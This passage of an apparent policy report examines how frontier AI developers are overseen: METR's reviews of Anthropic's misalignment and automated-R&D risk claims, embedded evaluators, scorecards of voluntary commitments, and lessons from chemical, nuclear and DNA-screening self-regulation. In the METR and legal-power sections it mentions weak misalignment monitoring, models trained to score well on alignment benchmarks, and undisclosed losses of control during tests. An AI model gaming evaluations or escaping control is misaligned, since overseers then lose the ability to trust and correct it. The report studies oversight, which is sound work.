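Opponents soon questioned the use of a wartime supply law for this purpose. Two weeks after Biden signed the order, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative group, asked the Commerce Department for records showing what statute allowed the department to demand the reports. In January 2024 the foundation sued to obtain them (AFPF, 2024). President Trump revoked the order a year later, so courts never fully tested its reporting duties.

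The order's reporting duty applied to every developer above the threshold, including any that would have refused a voluntary agreement. But companies mostly reported what they already knew about their own models, and a company that had tested its model badly would have passed on unreliable results. CAISI's agreements are better for correcting such errors because government experts run tests themselves. Requiring reports from all developers and testing some models directly would give the government more information than either does alone, but the United States has never had a lasting legal basis for both.

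### What METR could establish

Private evaluators also rely on developers' consent, and METR's work at Anthropic is the best documented example. Anthropic claimed in an August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models had been low in July. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

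Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

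Access to one unpublished document therefore changed an expert judgement about a safeguard. The reviewers could not tell whether the document was complete, because they could not independently examine the company's systems or incident records.

A second review in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more information, because Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most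 informative, saying that it could speed up other developers.

Outside readers must take that estimate largely on trust. They at least know that something is missing, because METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR had made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such a statement takes little effort to write and should be a minimum condition of any evaluation, since readers can't otherwise tell whether a result has been edited.

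Better access won't solve every problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing and verification is premature because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could prove false. Evaluators also have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Tests for cyber and biological skills are more mature, but METR's two reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research, not how much the models would help an attacker or a weapons maker.

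### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. METR's October review appeared five days later, but METR had taken it on under Anthropic's older terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave the six staff work computers and office space, and that it can't veto what they publish about risk. It can still require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

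OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
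| CAISI's agreements | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | No promise of public results |
| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR's six staff at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Access within a scope agreed with each one | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
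| Reporting under the 2023 order | Companies' own reports on training, security and test results | Reports went to the government, with no duty to publish |

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The METR staff have similar daily access but lack the examiners' authority. A federal bank examiner can question a bank's officers under oath, and the bank can't end the examination because it dislikes the findings. METR's broad access depends on Anthropic continuing to honour the agreement.

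Even so, these arrangements are better than reviewing a finished report. Someone with access to internal systems can look for incidents the report left out, ask an engineer why a monitor failed, and come back a month later to see whether anyone has fixed it. It is especially valuable that Anthropic no longer has a veto, because evaluators may soften a report if they know the client can suppress it.

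### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Embedded evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced its embedded assessors, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

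The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied to it. A company has good reason to control some information, even with trusted evaluators, because a leaked training method or security flaw could do harm. But if employees can't tell which conversations could get them punished, they will probably say less to evaluators, who may never learn what they missed. California's whistleblower rules for frontier AI offer limited help because they protect certain reports made to public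 authorities or within the company, and METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. A company's written agreement with an outside evaluator should therefore state what staff may share and promise not to punish them for sharing it.

### What requires a legal power

Voluntary access works well for measuring what a model can do. A willing developer can switch off the safeguards, explain how to get the best performance from the model and rerun a failed test the same day. An official with a court order but no help from the engineers would probably get a worse measurement.

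It is harder to establish a company's past conduct through voluntary cooperation. A tester who receives a model can't tell from the model alone whether managers ignored an earlier warning, whether staff ran a test five times and reported the best result, or whether the version on sale is the one tested. The answers are in internal messages, test logs and people's memories. California's case against OpenAI suggests how much an investigation can add. The state alleges that investigators learned of about three times as many losses of control during tests as OpenAI had disclosed.

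Developers with something to hide have the most reason to refuse access. If refusals were public, customers and insurers might treat them as a bad sign, and most developers would then have to give testers access. That pressure depends on a public list of participants, which the federal framework lacks. A legal power to demand documents prevents developers from refusing quietly, and a power to take testimony under oath also makes lying to an investigator a crime. Together, these powers would let an investigator read the records and hear both sides of a dispute such as the one over the OpenAI dismissals.

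The European Commission can already demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. US officials have no equivalent power designed for frontier AI, so their inquiries must fall within the scope of older laws, such as those on consumer protection or national defence. But even a broad subpoena produces only what somebody wrote down or remembers. If nobody at the company has measured how much a model helps a novice grow a virus, an investigator will need a laboratory and access to the model to measure it.

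## Whether companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Outsiders who can't demand a company's records have to judge whether it kept its promises from what it publishes and what other people find out. The best-studied promises are eight commitments that companies made to the White House, on subjects from red-teaming to watermarks. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and found public evidence for only about half of what the average company had promised.

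### How the 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the White House text. They used only evidence that the companies themselves had released by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately judged each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

The average score was 52% in the study's summary and 53% in its main text. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

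| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protection of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The overall average overstates how well the companies have kept their commitments on dual-use risks. Red-teaming, flaw reporting and the protection of weights matter most for preventing misuse, and all three are among the lowest-scoring commitments. Watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-made images and sound, raises the average, partly because the researchers gave full marks to the eight companies whose models produce neither.

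The two figures for model weights differ because of a similar choice. Palantir, a data-analysis company, does not appear to train frontier models. If Palantir is counted as failing, the average is 17% and 11 companies score zero. The study's detailed tables credit Palantir automatically, which raises the average to 23% and reduces the number of companies scoring zero to 10. No company met all three indicators through its own efforts.

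### One indicator in detail

For the indicator "Red teaming coverage of risks", for example, a company earned the point only if its published material showed that its red-teaming covered all five areas the White House text listed for testers to examine. These were biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattack; the use of tools and control of physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias.

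Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed. OpenAI qualified through the safety report for its o1 model. Amazon had published evidence of tests for weapons risks but not for self-copying or tool use, so it scored zero, the same as a company that had published nothing. Anthropic's pass looks a little generous, because the researchers justified it by citing national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not self-copying. But elsewhere in the study, they credit Anthropic with publishing tests of whether its model could replicate itself.

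The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%. If each had answered yes at random half the time, they would have agreed on about 240. This suggests that the criteria guided the scorers but left much to their judgement. Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score, so readers who disagree with one can change it and recalculate the result.

### What the scores cannot show

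A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that they found it had broken one. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore have an excellent programme for catching insiders who steal model weights and score zero because it had never mentioned the programme publicly. Secrecy is partly reasonable, since a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. But each of the three indicators on weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

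Other zeros went to companies that had already published the weights they were scored on protecting. They include Meta, which was assessed on Llama 3.3, and Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stability AI. The commitment covered proprietary and unreleased weights, so these companies may have had others to protect, but their zeros are weak evidence of a risk of theft. Automatic credit inflates other scores. Palantir, for example, earned half of its 14 points because it did not make the kinds of model that the indicators concerned.

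A point can also overstate what a company did. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. OpenAI received both points for rewarding people who report flaws. Yet months before the cut-off, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For instance, the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks.

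The largest gap in this evidence is that a high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything, because a company may have promised what it was already doing. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described outside experts testing the model for weapons risks, cyber skills and self-copying. It was published in March 2023, four months before OpenAI promised the White House such tests.

Measuring the pledge's effect would require scores from before and after it, for both signatories and similar companies that didn't sign. If signatories rose from 40% to 60% while the others rose from 30% to 45%, 15 of the signatories' 20 points would look like an industry-wide trend, leaving about 5 attributable to the pledge. Wang and colleagues scored each signatory once and scored no other companies, so they could not make this calculation.

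### Early signatories and Forum members

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for non-members. Each of the six members scored higher than every non-member.

These two findings are nearly the same, because the early group consisted of the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September group's average, so signing early didn't guarantee a good score. But it is a poor test case, because Microsoft had hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in early 2024, and a company in that position has little time to publish safety documents.

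Forum membership was enough to earn a company two points, one for sharing safety information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Taking those points away from the members alone would cut their lead from about 34 percentage points to 27, so the scoring rules can't account for most of the lead.

Company size explains little of the difference in scores either. Apple, Nvidia, IBM and Salesforce were all much bigger than Anthropic in 2024 and scored far lower. The type of business probably matters more. Adobe and Salesforce mostly sell other software, while Forum members sell access to frontier models and publish long technical reports about them, which gave the researchers plenty of material to assess.

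Prior interest in safety is the hardest influence to separate from membership. A company whose leaders already worried about dangerous capabilities would be more likely to sign early, join the Forum and publish its tests, even if neither the pledge nor the Forum affected its conduct. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, ten months after signing, so their records might help separate the two influences. If their practices improved faster after joining than those of companies that stayed out, that would be evidence that membership helped. Until somebody makes that comparison, the Forum's high average is weak evidence that joining makes a company safer.

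### Who published a policy after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because the signatories promised a specific document, a frontier safety policy, by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the 20 eventual signatories produced.

| Outcome | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published by the summit in May 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
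| Published later in 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| Published in early 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI (at first only a draft) |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Published no policy | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

Twelve of the 20 companies therefore published the policies they had promised, and the dates are some of the best evidence that a voluntary promise can change behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had policies before they made the pledge, so it didn't cause those. But most of the seven policies from early 2025 came out in the days just before the Paris summit, and companies acting purely on their own schedules would be unlikely to finish within the same fortnight.

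Some companies published on time but left out material they had promised. The Midas Project (2025) concluded in February that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled at least part of the pledge.

The companies that missed the deadline have faced no formal consequence. In June 2026, two years after the Seoul summit, Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also made a domestic pledge in December 2024 to assess models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can carry out cyberattacks and copy themselves, but it has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell how well it kept that promise.

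### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Even a company with a published policy can fall short of its commitments when it releases a model. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public releases. On 25 March 2025 it publicly released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models available, without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

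Google replied that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when it became generally available. Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Critics said the card lacked detail, and it did not mention Google's own frontier safety policy. Google published a fuller account at the end of April.

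Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The letter was organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google DeepMind replied that it was honouring the commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Google's defence is weak on the main point. An "experimental" label does not make a model less useful to someone planning an attack, and outside experts could not examine Google's safety case during the weeks when people were already using the model. A clear breach is harder to prove. Under the Seoul text, companies were supposed to be open about how they carried out their commitments, but they had no deadline for reporting on each model and could withhold sensitive information. The White House commitment, which dealt directly with reports on new models, set no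 deadline either. Google could therefore publish late and still claim to have kept both promises.

### What newer scorecards find

Wang and colleagues measured companies' conduct against a fixed text, while the nonprofit SaferAI examined the policies that companies wrote for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 published policies with 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

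These low marks partly reflect a demanding standard, since those industries had decades to develop their methods. A hypothetical company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, which is a better measure of what is practical now. Stelling and colleagues also found that most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company that promised only to consider a pause can keep that commitment without pausing.

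The most recent broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which was published in July and covers evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. On risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

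The most worrying result for dual-use capabilities is that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review, although Anthropic had run one on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Almost no company had secured a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after its staff were already using the model widely. Embedded evaluators have since started work at Anthropic and OpenAI, which may improve the next grades for independent review.

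The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause near a danger threshold. Such changes make it harder to judge whether companies have kept their commitments. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026, so a fair account of whether Anthropic kept its policy must specify which version applied at the time. Stelling and colleagues add that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

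Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the institute's index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in their own controls. That may be a fair objection to some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has never published the policy it promised in Seoul.

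All three scorecards put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at or near the top, but they rely mostly on public documents, which favours companies that write a lot about safety. The institute also used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence on safety policies, so their similar rankings in that area are not fully independent. The scorecards are more convincing about specific omissions, such as a missing policy or an untested risk, than about small differences in rank.

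### Three ways to write a better promise

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future commitments. First, each commitment should state its goal and what would count as proof of meeting it, unlike the White House wording about "protecting children". Second, a company's commitments should suit its role. A firm without its own models, for example, should not have to commit to guarding model weights. Third, the public should be able to verify compliance, for example through a report from each company six months after signing on what it did for each commitment and what it changed as a result.

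The Seoul commitments, which predate the study, did better on the first two. They had a deadline and a named document, and they dealt only with severe risks from frontier AI, although they included companies such as IBM and Samsung that build few frontier models. They were only partly verifiable, because anybody can check whether a policy exists, but checking whether the company follows it requires information that the company controls.

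The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to meeting all three recommendations. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers must define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and must estimate when their models will reach it. The safety chapter is aimed at developers of the most powerful models. The AI Office can verify what signatories report, but the public sees much less and must trust the regulator to check. The Code is probably this precise in good part because it is backed by law, which gives companies a reason to accept detailed terms.

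The White House accord of September 2026 is the only major commitment made since Wang and colleagues' study, and it does not follow most of the study's advice. It is reasonably well targeted, since five of the six signatories develop frontier models, but its terms are vague and it gives the public no way to check whether companies comply. A researcher repeating the study on the accord could confirm that a company had hired an auditor and formed a committee, but would have little public evidence of what the auditor found or whether the company fixed it.

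## What voluntary programmes achieved in the chemical, nuclear and gene synthesis industries

AI companies' safety promises are too recent to show how well such promises hold up over decades, but other industries with dangerous products have longer records. American chemical makers adopted a shared safety programme with no real penalties, and researchers later compared its members' pollution with that of other firms. Nuclear power companies founded a private body that inspects and grades every plant. Companies that make DNA to order began screening their orders voluntarily, and the US government is now making verified screening a condition of research funding.

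### Responsible Care

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived near a plant distinguished between companies. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association created the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership, but firms could avoid the programme by staying out of the association.

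Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes specified activities for firms to carry out but not results to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices.

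Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of the study. Competition law also limited the penalties it could impose. One of its board members described the approach as gentle persuasion without tough enforcement behind it.

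### How members' pollution compared

Supporters expected the programme to work anyway, because firms would learn from each other and laggards would be embarrassed in front of their peers. Sceptics expected firms with poor records to join to improve their reputations and then do little. King and Lenox tested these predictions using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

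The data came from toxic emissions reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required plants to file. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were. A chemical that required emergency action after a one-pound spill counted 5,000 times as much per pound as one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This kept plants from looking badly managed just because they were large or used unavoidably dirty processes.

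Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to join. After 1990, members' scores also improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members' scores. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' annual changes, but it was statistically significant and the opposite of what supporters had hoped. When King and Lenox looked at whether firms changed after joining or leaving, the estimate was still negative but no longer significant, partly because few firms had done either. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

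The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but firms outside Responsible Care accounted for most of the acceleration in that decline. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members. An industry-wide total would have hidden this difference and made the programme look like a success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it, though other changes in the 1990s could also explain the difference.

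A simple comparison of members and non-members can mislead if the firms that join are those that expect the most trouble in cutting pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if local politics forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. The New Jersey clean-up doesn't directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so the Louisiana plant can help to show the effect of membership itself.

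Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study with fewer plants, found increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee, and only under some methods. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

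Membership could make matters worse by protecting poor performers. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" because outsiders find it harder to tell firms apart when all have signed the same code, and because a member can argue after an accident that it followed accepted practice. Negligence law gives voluntary AI commitments some force against companies that ignore them, but it could similarly protect a company that follows a weak industry standard.

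In separate work on industrial accidents, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reported better results for the programme's members. One possible reason is that an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. If so, a voluntary programme will do more to prevent accidents that hurt its members than harm to outsiders.

### Outside certification

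By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to its reply to critics in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* explains that Responsible Care began to require independent certification of every participant in 2005. According to a federal report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

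The data in the two pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, before certification began. The studies give good reason to distrust a code without outside checks, but they can't show how much the checks later achieved. The effect of the checks depends heavily on what a certifier examines, because one who confirms only that a firm has a plan for reducing waste could approve a plan that reduces very little.

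### How nuclear power companies inspect each other

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and also told the industry to set and police its own "standards of excellence". Two months later, in December, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

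Another presidential commission, set up after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, studied INPO as a model for the oil industry. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites, run by 26 utilities, every two years. An inspection takes five or six weeks:

1. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks analysing data from the plant. About a third are permanent inspectors, and a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest come from other companies for that inspection only.
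2. The team spends two weeks at the plant. It reviews equipment, maintenance and training, and watches operators handle exercises in a simulator.
3. The inspectors take a week to write their report, and perhaps another to go through it with INPO's president.
4. The plant's managers set out how they will fix each problem. INPO follows weak plants more closely and arranges help from stronger ones.

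INPO doesn't publish its assessments, and it removes the site's name before sharing useful lessons with other plants. But every plant receives a grade at a conference of chief executives, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, so the people whose opinion matters most to a utility's chief executive see the results. Claims Journal (2010) reports that attendance is compulsory and that the executives responsible for poor performers must answer for them. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two nuclear units and knew less about its coal plants.

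A bad grade can also raise a reactor's insurance costs, because the industry's collective insurer considers the grade when it sets them, World Nuclear News reports in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down a plant or delay its start until they had resolved particular safety problems.

### The regulator behind the inspectors

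*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, is the best-known study of INPO. Its title refers to the companies' shared fate. Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, as King and Lenox report, but thought it had unusual advantages. The industry had few companies, government regulation limited competition between them, and INPO could rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

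When a company resisted, INPO could tell the regulator, the NRC. By 2000 it had twice passed its assessment to the NRC, which could then carry out its own inspection. In one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that INPO also met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants.

Claims Journal attributes INPO's success to chief executives and private peer review rather than to federal authority. Peer pressure probably accounts for most of INPO's everyday influence, since INPO has so rarely turned to the regulator. But the threat of reporting a plant to the NRC can be effective even if INPO rarely uses it, because it gives executives a reason to listen to INPO first.

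The arrangement also weakened public oversight. After Three Mile Island, the NRC looked for a way to judge how well companies managed their plants. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) recounts that demands for measurable criteria blocked a formal standard, while the industry resisted intrusive inspections of its management. In the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO on this. The public therefore relied on assessments it couldn't read, from a body run by the companies being assessed.

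INPO's effect is also harder to measure than Responsible Care's. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every firm usually joins such a programme at about the same time, which leaves few non-members for comparison. The NRC also regulated and inspected the same plants over the same years. The case for INPO's success therefore depends on Rees's detailed account of how INPO changed behaviour rather than on a statistical comparison.

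### How DNA suppliers screen orders

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. Researchers use this DNA to study disease and develop vaccines, but someone could try to order part of a dangerous pathogen. The risk became clear in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s that suppliers could choose to use. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, later wrote a common protocol for its members.

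Suppliers compare the ordered sequence with stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, known as sequences of concern, and verify the customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier should establish that the customer has a legitimate use for it. US health department guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, also recommends keeping records of transfers of such sequences.

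AI makes this screening both more important and more difficult. If a chatbot helps someone plan an attack despite its filters, a DNA supplier may still be able to stop the order. But AI tools can also design new biological sequences, and NTI warns in *Innovation Enables Responsibility* that a determined attacker could use them to evade screening. Google DeepMind's prototype, SynthID Bio, watermarks AI-designed proteins without degrading their function. A watermark could give suppliers more information about where a design came from, but only if the design tool added one.

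### From optional screening to a funding condition

In April 2024 the White House published a framework requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main differences between the two.

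| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same, including subrecipients |
| Screening tool | Each supplier chose its own | The federal standards body NIST must verify it |
| Proof of compliance | Suppliers vouched for themselves | NIST tests screening tools and suppliers |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers reported them | Screening services must also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |
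| Benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory | Rules covered their sale | A machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions |

The new policy takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers will have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so administrators have a strong reason to check what their laboratories buy.

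The rule is enforced through federal funding, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen orders. According to the policy, responsible suppliers have also had to compete with firms that skip the safeguards. Cautious AI developers face the same pressure when they lose business. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the entire domestic market. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, were before Congress in November 2026. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials had called for mandatory screening that June in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

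Scientists who commented on the November policy welcomed it but doubted that it was enough. 王 (2026) relays their remarks from *Science* in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST had much to do in little time without assured funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that some important terms were still vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules cover only new benchtop machines and that makers don't have to take back old ones. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

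The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In August 2026, Berita Harian reported that the government planned tighter controls on the use of AI in gene-making technology (*Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi*, 2026). The European Commission proposed EU-wide duties for suppliers in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

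Screening still falls far short of its supporters' own standards. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) adds that disclosures by suppliers and governments shouldn't let attackers work out which companies are likely to let an order through. That limits how far publicity can enforce screening, since naming the worst supplier would also show attackers where to place an order.

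### When self-regulation has worked

According to King's article for the Tuck School, members of effective programmes face discipline from outside groups or the threat of regulation, have their compliance evaluated clearly and impartially, and have a forum in which to update the rules. Responsible Care had the forum but lacked impartial evaluation for more than a decade, while INPO had all three features.

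| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Gene synthesis | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | About 1,500 in the study, roughly a tenth of them members | 26 utilities | Many suppliers, plus makers of benchtop machines | A few leading developers, plus others with capable open-weight models |
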